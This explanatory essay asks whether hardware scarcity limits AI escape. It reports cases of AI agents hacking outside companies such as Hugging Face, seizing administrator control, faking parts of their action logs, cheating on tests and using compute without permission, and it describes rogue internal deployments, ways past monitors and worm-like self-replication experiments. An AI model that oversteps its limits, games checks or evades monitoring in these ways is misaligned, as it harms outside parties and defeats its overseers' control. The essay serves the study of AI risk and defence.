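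OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the software service, and the security team found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

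Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

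The agents needed no GPUs outside OpenAI. They launched much of the attack from a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, but the sandbox only had to run commands and pass on data. The same attack would have been expensive for an escaped model. If we use GLM-5.3 as a stand-in for OpenAI's models and assume that 16 agents share each server of eight H200s, 700 agents would need 44 servers, which would cost about $1,300 an hour in total. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on the size of OpenAI's models. Because OpenAI paid for the computing power, the agents had more of it during the breakout than a newly escaped model could probably afford.

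### Anthropic's four incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

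| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
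| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

These incidents were much smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent working for about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that any agent tried to coordinate with others. The agents also had less to overcome, because the misconfigured test environment gave them internet access they had been told they lacked.

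Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had ignored strong evidence that they were not. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

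Mythos 5 also looked for money to get a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It tried to use credentials for payment companies and searched for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, so it used a free email service instead. The money was for its assigned task, not to rent a server, but an agent trying to pay for its own inference would need the same skills.

### Did any weights leave?

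None of these companies has reported that a model copied its weights to an outside computer, but that doesn't prove that no model did.

OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face incident doesn't address whether agents reached or copied any weights. According to the technical report, after the attack, on 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside the company and obtained credentials for other internal systems, including one that stores secrets. The report's account of this intrusion doesn't mention weights. METR can't settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and everything after 13 July. Anthropic's summary of its four incidents describes attacks on outside systems and doesn't mention weights either. It says the models pursued no goals beyond their assigned exercises, which makes an attempt to copy weights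 unlikely.

Afterwards, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the internal model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. We can't tell from these steps whether OpenAI suspected a theft, because it would have wanted to keep anyone from running the model either way.

The LessWrong post calling for proof from OpenAI started an argument about who should have to prove what. Its author thought it fairly unlikely that a copy of the model was running on someone else's computer, but wanted OpenAI to rule this out with strong evidence, and to do the same after every sandbox escape. The author argued that "probably fine" shouldn't be good enough for AI companies, because other dangerous industries have to show that serious failures are extremely rare.

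Several commenters thought the demand made little sense without some sign that weights had leaked. They expected OpenAI to keep the weights on separate, much better protected servers than the sandbox, because a leaked model could cost the company a lot of money. One argued that an agent moving through OpenAI's own network towards the weights would set off many more alarms than one attacking an outside company.

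Another commenter pointed out that people had already asked OpenAI for more openness. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had called for "radical transparency" and wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The post's author replied that Delangue had not asked for proof that the weights were still in place. The author also asked whether agents could have tampered with the logs, and whether anyone should trust an investigation that relied heavily on AI.

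The reports from late August strengthen both sides. The cluster that the agents took over supported the virtual machines that ran their commands, which fits the view that the weights were elsewhere. The agents did move private files, but one that OpenAI describes was 731 MB. Kimi K3's weights are more than 2,000 times larger, so transferring them would be harder to miss.

But the agents spent six days attacking OpenAI's own systems before the alert on 19 July, so movement through the company's network was less conspicuous than the commenter expected. The credentials they obtained might also have opened other systems. The worry about logs has some basis too, since METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record of their actions, although all the fakes it found were small and obvious tests. Its researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved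 in the attack, to read most of the material. They saw no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule it out.

The weights therefore probably stayed where they were, mainly because the agents had a different goal and would have had to reach separate systems to get the weights. But the demand for proof was reasonable, because only OpenAI has the records of what left its weight storage.

### Moving only the harness

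Authorised users already routinely run agents on their own computers while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers, as Shlegeris does with the Claude agent on his laptop. An unauthorised agent would need the same setup, plus a way to get the provider to accept its requests.

People have used stolen access to run AI models on someone else's hardware. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen keys to get into Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. A key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer, so whoever holds it can use the models at that customer's expense, without any GPUs of their own. Microsoft said that the group had collected exposed customer credentials from public websites, built software to get around the service's safeguards, and resold access to people who used it to make harmful images. Microsoft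 revoked the group's access after discovering the scheme, and in February 2025 it named four of the people it held responsible, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

AI agents have used other people's credentials without being told to, but the published reports don't describe any agent using them to run a model. OpenAI (2026) found that, besides the Hugging Face accounts, its agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage the attack and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. An agent that can find and use a key for a storage service could probably do the same with a key for an AI service. It might not think to, and these agents had no need to, because OpenAI was already running them.

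The agents installed small programs outside OpenAI. In May, they used exposed credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, and in July they left a program on its servers that fetched their instructions and returned the results. These programs carried out orders from agents at OpenAI. None of the published accounts describes an agent setting up a harness, which would have had to call the model itself and keep the agent going after OpenAI ended its run.

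Buying inference can cost less than running a copy, because a customer of an AI service usually pays only for the text that the model reads and writes, while eight rented H200s cost about $695 a day even when the model is idle. Large operations are still expensive. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits during its six days there, mostly to have agents read the transcripts. But a single agent could get by on a tiny fraction of that.

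A harness can also switch models. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, September 2026) reported that the security company Irregular had seen an AI agent change its own underlying model, which the article calls "agentic self-modification". An agent that lost access to one model might be able to continue with another if it had an account with a second provider. Its notes and instructions would carry over because they are text, but its weights would be entirely different. This raises the same question of identity as distillation does.

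The Hugging Face incident shows how much one agent can pass to another as text. The agent that had started the main message board was running low on budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then coordinated hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found credentials and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software service.

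### Cutting off access

A serious weakness of both routes is that the agent stops working when the provider stops running the model. An agent with its own copy of the weights on outside hardware doesn't depend on the developer in this way.

The Hugging Face attack faded partly for this reason. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including several that had been coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. When those agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, some decided to wait. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all inference on the internal model, so any harness calling it from outside would have stopped getting answers.

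The provider can also see everything the agent sends the model and everything the model sends back. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

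A provider can't cut off an agent it doesn't know about. Hugging Face couldn't tell which company's model was attacking it, so it didn't know whom to ask to stop it. OpenAI could shut down a research model that few people used, but shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol would have affected all its customers. To stop a harness using a public model, the provider would have to find one account among a great many. A stolen key makes this harder because the account belongs to a real customer. Several companies may sell access to an open-weight model, so an agent blocked by one can move to another.

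Even a single company can take time to find every running version of its own models. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of internal models, but six days later it found another version still running.

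## Does a rogue deployment inside the developer need new hardware?

If a company can overlook a version of its own model that is still running, it might also overlook a rogue internal deployment that an agent started.

The hardware argument applies less to a rogue deployment inside the developer than to any other kind of escape. Premises 2 and 3 could both be true and make no difference, because the developer already owns the chips, stores the weights close to them and lets agents start jobs on them. The developer also pays for the chips, so the model doesn't need to earn money to rent them. A limit on outgoing data doesn't help either, because the weights never leave the company. Over a 100-gigabit connection between two of the company's own servers, the 10 TB of the hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model would take about 13 minutes to copy, and companies have to copy weights this way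 whenever they set up another inference server.

Leike's rule of thumb about the developer's servers also fails here, because the developer could still switch the model off but may not know that there is anything to switch off.

Agents can start jobs because employees want them to. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video essay from a non-profit that covers AI risk, says people at technology companies commonly let an agent inherit all their permissions and act without asking each time. An agent working for a research scientist may be able to use the same tools and start the same jobs as the scientist. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Mythos Preview, says the company uses the model heavily as an autonomous agent, including for work that involves computing resources. The model has no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic thinks it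 can't rely on such restrictions alone to rule out any of the six routes to harm that it examined. The six include "persistent rogue internal deployment" and self-exfiltration, which Anthropic had already listed separately in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025).

### An extra harness or an extra copy

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This covers two arrangements with very different hardware needs.

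In one kind of rogue deployment, only the harness is unauthorised. It runs on an ordinary machine inside the company and sends requests to the same inference servers that everyone else uses. In the other kind, somebody or something has loaded an unauthorised copy of the model onto other company machines.

| | Unauthorised harness | Unauthorised copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Already loaded on the normal inference servers | Needs permission to read the files |
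| Chips | A small share of the inference servers' time | Enough GPU memory for the whole model |
| Other needs | An ordinary machine, and an account that the inference service accepts | An ordinary machine for the harness, and inference software |
| What the developer could notice | Requests passing through its normal service | Access to the weights, and a long job on many chips |

The published figures for GLM-5.3 give a rough idea of the difference. In SemiAnalysis's test, one B300 chip handled about 34,500 tokens per second in total. An agent that writes 38 tokens per second and reads ten tokens for each one it writes would use about 1.2% of that capacity. A separate copy of the model would need three B300s just to hold its weights at 8 bits, roughly 250 times as much hardware, and would occupy them even when idle.

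An unauthorised copy also needs the weights, which some companies guard more closely than their chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI both required two people to approve access to model weights in May 2026, so an agent would have had to persuade somebody else to approve its request. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta. An agent at Anthropic or OpenAI that had obtained enough chips for a copy might therefore still have been unable to get the weights. The rule would not stop an unauthorised harness, because a harness doesn't need access to the weight files.

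The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a borderline case. OpenAI had started their runs, so they began as an authorised deployment, but nobody had approved what they went on to do.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March of that year. For it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used these models.

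METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its finding that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. But METR also concluded that agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours describes the finding in terms of means, motive and opportunity, and adds that it applied to all four companies.

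METR tested the agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked the companies what agents did for them. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as it was easy to check whether they were making progress. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they succeeded with programs that would take a person weeks. Starting a job on a cluster is easy by comparison, and the agent finds out quickly whether it has worked.

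According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could get roughly as much computing power as its human user had access to, and could use it to set up machines that run further agents. That computing power was enough to run about one copy of a frontier model, which would take about 35 B300 chips for the hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model.

METR drew its evidence about motive from real incidents and from cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one difficult programming task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

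An agent can have a reason to seek more computing power even without long-term ambitions. Companies usually give agents a limited budget, and 80,000 Hours sees this as the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. In one incident, Opus 4.6 had instructions to solve a problem by using GPT-3.5 through an account that had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scoring checked only its output, then searched online for a free AI model and used that. It responded to a shortage of computing power by finding some that it had no permission to use, although this wasn't an escape.

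METR tested the opportunity for a rogue deployment by placing one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a hostile model would. He disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, although METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. A model's notes are harder to keep private. METR found that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, so a model planning a rogue deployment would have to do much of its planning in text the company could read. It would have to do this before the deployment existed, while still under the company's normal monitoring.

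Rein's exercise tested Anthropic's defences against a skilled human, and the models of the time were much worse at this kind of work than he was. METR judged overall that a small rogue deployment by these models was plausible, but its summary does not describe any agent that had secretly started one.

### What would limit such a deployment

An agent inside an AI company wouldn't have to pay for chips, but the supply is limited. Shared clusters normally have a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and decides which of them get chips. Teams have quotas, and an urgent job can push a less important one off the machines. A rogue copy would compete with training runs, experiments and paying customers, without a manager to argue for its priority. AI companies publish little about how they allocate chips, so it is hard to say how strong this limit is. It should affect a rogue copy much more than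 a rogue harness, which can use the inference servers the company already runs.

Accounting also limits a rogue deployment, because every job has an owner, uses a measurable number of chip-hours and has to appear on some team's bill. 80,000 Hours lists billing records, cloud logs and network monitoring among the things a rogue agent would have to get past. If somebody became suspicious, the agent's transcripts, its commands and the cloud records would all have to fit the same innocent explanation, and a single inconsistency could expose the agent.

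Rein thought any one rogue action by a badly misaligned Claude had a fair chance of going unnoticed. But achieving anything significant would take many actions, and he expected Anthropic to catch the model within a few days, or weeks at most. By then it might have planted a few flaws to make later sabotage easier, but the company could find and fix most of them.

The models were also bad at planning how to avoid detection. Rein wrote out 32 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling which would work. Agents drew attention to themselves with clumsy attempts at concealment and incoherent excuses. They had similar trouble with honest work that needed judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and earned nothing in any of four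 runs. METR's explanation is that agents do well when they can try something, see the result and try again, which may not be possible for an agent hiding from an investigation.

These results are from early 2026, and newer models are better at many things. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its June release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. The tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, it still made poor choices about what information and measures of success to focus on. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, from October, Rein (2026) still thought AIs were relatively bad at concealment, because the recent incidents had left so much evidence in logs and written reasoning. He warned that records are useful only while an agent can't tamper with them, and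 wanted companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. Records of who is using which chips need the same protection.

The limits METR identified also depend on someone actively investigating. People need a reason to start an investigation, and OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the Hugging Face attack but did not stop the tests.

### Does scarcity help the defender?

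A shortage of chips gives people a reason to notice when some are missing, because a team waiting for chips will want to know who has them. When half a cluster is idle, people may not care that an unknown job is using 35 chips.

A team is more likely to notice the missing chips than someone tracking the whole company's usage. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips and one copy of its best model takes 35, or 0.007% of the total. Somebody who tracked the company's overall usage to within 1% could be wrong by 5,000 chips, so they wouldn't notice the copy. But a team with an allocation of 256 chips would lose almost 14% of them. Because an agent can get roughly what its human user can get, the chips would probably come out of one person's or one team's allocation, where somebody has a good chance of missing them.

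An unauthorised harness, by contrast, would need little hardware. At about 1% of a chip per agent, a hundred agents would use little more than one chip's worth of time on the inference servers, and no user would notice the delay. To detect it, the developer has to rely on knowing which account sent each request and what the request was for.

A rogue deployment is harder to spot now that agents do so much of the legitimate work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which includes Anthropic's massive internal spending on computing power to speed up AI research and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business. If he is right, it is also ordinary for an agent to start other agents and keep them running overnight, so a rogue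 deployment would look much like the jobs around it.

Scarcity also has a drawback for the defender, because tight budgets give agents a motive to look for extra computing power. A company could reduce that motive by giving agents larger budgets, but it would then be less likely to notice waste.

Hardware scarcity probably helps against a separate copy of a large model and against any deployment that grows, but it does little against a few extra agents on the normal servers. Those agents would struggle to expand without attracting attention, but they might not need to expand to sabotage a particular piece of research or plant a flaw in some code.

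### A low estimate of risk

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The two main models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) were Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to misbehave without getting caught.

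Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

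The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

An estimate that depends on what models can't do has to be revised as they improve, and inside the developer there is no hardware barrier to stop a more capable model. METR said in its summary of the Frontier Risk Report that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. Ajeya Cotra co-led the Frontier Risk Report but gives her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months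 ahead, because nobody knows how abruptly AI systems might improve once they are doing AI research themselves. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to work on safety, which would give them more time to find out what is running on their machines.

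## What have replication experiments on GPU servers shown?

A model spreading outside its developer can't use the company's cluster, so it has to take control of one machine after another. Three research teams have tested whether agents can do this. The agents copied only open-weight models small enough to run on one or two data-centre chips.

### Copying with access already granted

The earliest of these experiments, at Fudan University in Shanghai, did not include a break-in. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* describes tests of 32 open-weight models on a server with eight A800 GPUs, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The original agent ran in an environment with seven of the GPUs, and the copy had to run in a separate environment with the eighth.

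The team gave each agent login details for the second environment and told it to replicate itself there. The agent had to move the files, install any missing software, and start both the model and its harness. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, succeeded seven times each. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, which can run on a fairly ordinary PC, succeeded three times.

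The larger of the two best models would take up 246 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but the copy had only one chip with 80 GB of memory. The copy therefore presumably ran at lower precision or partly from ordinary memory.

The team chose open-weight models because it wanted a copy that could keep running on its own. A "copy" of a closed model would still send its requests to the developer's server.

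The experiment showed that by early 2025 quite small language models could install a language model on a machine the researchers had supplied, but not that they could get a machine themselves.

### Breaking in first

In the Palisade experiment, Air and colleagues also required the agent to break into the machine. UK AISI's RepliBench had scored the steps of replication as separate tasks, but here the agent had to complete all of them in one run. It received the target's address, some standard command-line tools and an instruction to break in and set up a working copy of a model, but it wasn't told what the target's weakness was. The run counted as a success once the copy answered requests.

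| Model running the agent | Where that model ran | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
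| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Agents sometimes refused the task, usually because it looked like unauthorised access. The success rates exclude these runs, so Qwen3.6-27B's 33% is 16 out of 48 runs rather than 16 out of 59. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do when it tries, but it overstates how often such an instruction leads to a working copy. Counting refusals as failures would lower the larger Qwen model's rate from 19% to 7%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. Air and colleagues don't regard refusals as much of a defence for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

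The Qwen models installed copies of themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from files the researchers had made available. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a vulnerable server and set up another developer's model there.

Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size, but that result doesn't justify strong conclusions.

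With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and from 10% to 33% for the larger one, and the two used different harnesses. The two 35-billion-parameter models make a better comparison because they are the same size and ran on the same chip. The older one took full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working copy. Its successor needed no more hardware to take full control in 25 of 31 runs and produce four working copies.

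Breaking into the target was easier for the Claude models than getting a working copy to run there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left only two working copies. Opus 4.5 also got in every time and produced six copies in 37 runs. Opus 4.6 produced 29 in 36. That improvement came almost entirely from getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine, which is closer to system administration than to hacking. The Qwen models failed at both stages in some runs. Air and colleagues attribute many of the later failures to agents running out of context or time, and a better harness could help with both.

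### A chain across four machines

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and each copy has to be able to make the next. To test whether an AI agent could do this, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, three with an A100 GPU and one with an H100. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single instruction, then left it alone. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, with the last copy still working.

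Moving the model's 54 GB of weights in the roughly 54 minutes available at each step would require an average transfer rate of at least 17 MB per second. None of the rented machines had a limit that prevented this.

The chain shows that this can happen, but the runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B give a better idea of how often. Copies made in the first stage produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs against a second target, and copies from that stage did so in 6 of 94 runs against later targets, again excluding refusals. If each copy had only one try, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three stages. That is far below the 81% in the headlines, though it underestimates the worm's chances because real copies could try again.

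Palisade also published a simulator that projects how such chains would grow. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it reaches 13,000 copies in twelve hours with Opus 4.6's figures, a number the researchers call an upper limit. The projection assumes an unlimited supply of targets. It also combines Opus 4.6's skill with Qwen's size, because Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen rather than itself, and the copies were only as capable as Qwen. Even at Qwen's size, 13,000 copies would need 26,000 H100s.

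### Captured machines without GPUs

Most computers on an office network could not run any of these models. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm that could use such computers anyway. They released it in a sealed-off network of 33 simulated computers, including servers, Windows machines and household-type devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on one chip with 80 GB of memory.

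The team ran the seven-day experiment 15 times. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and set up a working agent on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The agents sometimes rewrote their own code, so the researchers didn't trust the worm's logs and checked each machine independently.

Only five of the 33 computers were meant to have GPUs, so at least 15 of the 20 that the worm typically reached had none. The worm installed only the harness on those computers, without the model. When an agent there needed the model to choose its next step, the harness sent a request back to the machine that the harness had come from. The request moved up the chain in this way until it reached a machine that could get an answer from the model, and the answer returned along the same route. The agents could therefore use the model remotely without an outside provider.

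In these 15 runs, though, the model never ran on a captured machine. The team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run all the experiments at once, so it put the GPUs in a shared pool outside the test network, and the pool handled every request to the model. Each worm could therefore make about ten requests at a time, roughly as many as if it had captured a few GPU machines. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly.

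In a separate test of the missing step, the researchers attached real GPUs to the five machines, gave the agent administrator access and asked it to set up the model and a new agent there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when it only had to install the new agent. Running the model is therefore still the harder part, although most attempts succeeded. The worm also had purpose-built tools for installing itself, which the Palisade agents lacked.

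Together, the two tests suggest that a worm could sustain itself by running its model on stolen GPUs, but Guan and colleagues never ran the complete cycle in one experiment. They argue that such a worm has no single point of failure, because requests can move to another captured GPU when one disappears. The main runs couldn't test this because the same pool answered every request. Even if requests can move this way, the agents on other machines would have no model to use if defenders found all the worm's GPU machines.

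The worm was also slow. It needed hundreds of answers from the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. Older worms, which repeat one prepared attack, have infected hundreds of thousands of computers in that time. Faster chips and better models would narrow the difference in speed.

### Weak targets and scarce GPUs

Both teams made their targets easy. Each Palisade target had one simple flaw and no defences around it. In the Toronto network, every machine had at least one known weakness, none ran security software, and each could reach all the others. The setup suited Guan and colleagues' aim, which was to test whether the worm could work out an attack for each machine. But it makes the 62% figure useless as a forecast for a real company, where the vulnerable machines would be scattered among well-maintained ones.

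Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said of the Palisade experiment that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that O'Reilly thought the outcome might be far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly agreed that this was probably the first time a model had broken into a server to copy itself there, but said that malware has been copying itself for decades. His main objection was that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new machine would be so conspicuous that a skilled attacker would never do it.

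Air and colleagues don't answer O'Reilly directly, but their paper addresses the same points. They concede that the targets lacked the protections of real systems. They are less convinced that a transfer would be detected, because companies that own GPU servers routinely move large models and one more transfer may not stand out. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies typically take ten days to discover an intruder, according to a figure they cite.

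That figure covers intrusions of every kind, many much harder to notice than this one, so it probably overstates how long a 119 GB transfer would go unnoticed. O'Reilly's objection is strong for an ordinary office network, where no other traffic looks like such a transfer, but weaker for a company that works with AI models, which is also where the GPUs are. It doesn't apply to the machines in the Toronto experiment that received only a harness. Those machines left other traces because the researchers had deliberately not taught the worm to hide, and Guan and colleagues list several regular patterns that monitoring tools could look for.

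Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding a server with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into. They didn't test this step, because they named the target in the agent's instructions and made sure it had the right chips.

Nobody seems to know how many such servers there are. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory for their model. But large companies presumably protect most of those chips, and the estimate does not show how many an outsider could reach.

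The number of chips an agent could take over matters more for large models than for small ones. If one chip in ten thousand, a share chosen only for illustration, were in a server that an agent could find and take over, that would be at least 1,500 chips. They could hold 1,500 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, but fewer than 50 of Kimi K3 on a setup like Hyperstack's, which used 32 H100s. The Kimi K3 copies would also require the chips to be in the right groups, with fast connections between them.

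The shortage may ease, as Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking and GPUs to become more common. They note that Qwen3.6-27B is already within the size range that Epoch AI considers feasible to run on a gaming card, although they ran it only on data-centre chips. Defenders will also have AI agents, and The Decoder calls the future balance between the two sides an open question.

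For small open-weight models, hardware requirements are no longer much of a barrier to escape. One chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour is enough to run a model that can break into a weak server and leave a working copy of itself there. These models are still limited by the supply of servers that are both suitable and badly protected, and by their own unreliability, though they are quickly becoming more reliable. All of Palisade's results predate the current generation of models, so they are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

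### From Qwen to a closed frontier model

These results do not carry over to a closed model such as Mythos, because the closed models in the Palisade experiment never handled their own weights. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to reach Anthropic's weight storage and get several terabytes past the limits on outgoing data. The experiment tested neither step. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, explains that the researchers used Qwen for this reason, but shorter accounts of "AI copying itself" can easily leave out this distinction.

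The copies were also small. Kimi K3 takes up 13 times as much space as the largest model that any agent installed in the Palisade experiment, and the hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model would need five linked servers. An agent would have to capture several suitable machines in the same place and make them work together, which none of the three teams asked an agent to do. Opus 4.6's success with a two-chip model suggests that the software setup might not hold a strong model back for long, but it doesn't show that a model could find the machines.

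The agents in these experiments were mostly following instructions, so whether a closed model would try to copy itself is a separate question. Air and colleagues cite earlier research on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents about how Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. That research tested whether the model would try and did not require a copy to run anywhere. The Palisade experiment produced running copies, but of a different model. Watkins told Live Science that he thinks Mythos needs too many resources to replicate itself. Both results are consistent with his view, but neither tests it.

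## Can a model spread across cheap devices without a data centre?

In October 2025, most computers had neither a language model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Import AI 432*, he described prototype malware from the security company Dreadnode that used a small model on the victim's computer to look for a way to gain administrator rights. It worked, but only on machines such as gaming desktops and new PCs with AI chips. By August 2026, however, Clark thought some AI agents might end up running on other people's machines and copying themselves beyond human control (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*).

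Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) on 12 October 2026. The paper argues that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-of-things devices, which are everyday products with a computer and a network connection inside, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. If this is right, premise 3 of the hardware argument fails for small models, because such devices are neither scarce nor closely watched.

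### Three separate tests

The study's best-known results come from three different tests. No model running on cheap devices copied itself to more cheap devices in any of these tests.

| Test | Model that chose the steps | Model that had to run on the devices | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model | None, since the researchers set it up | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
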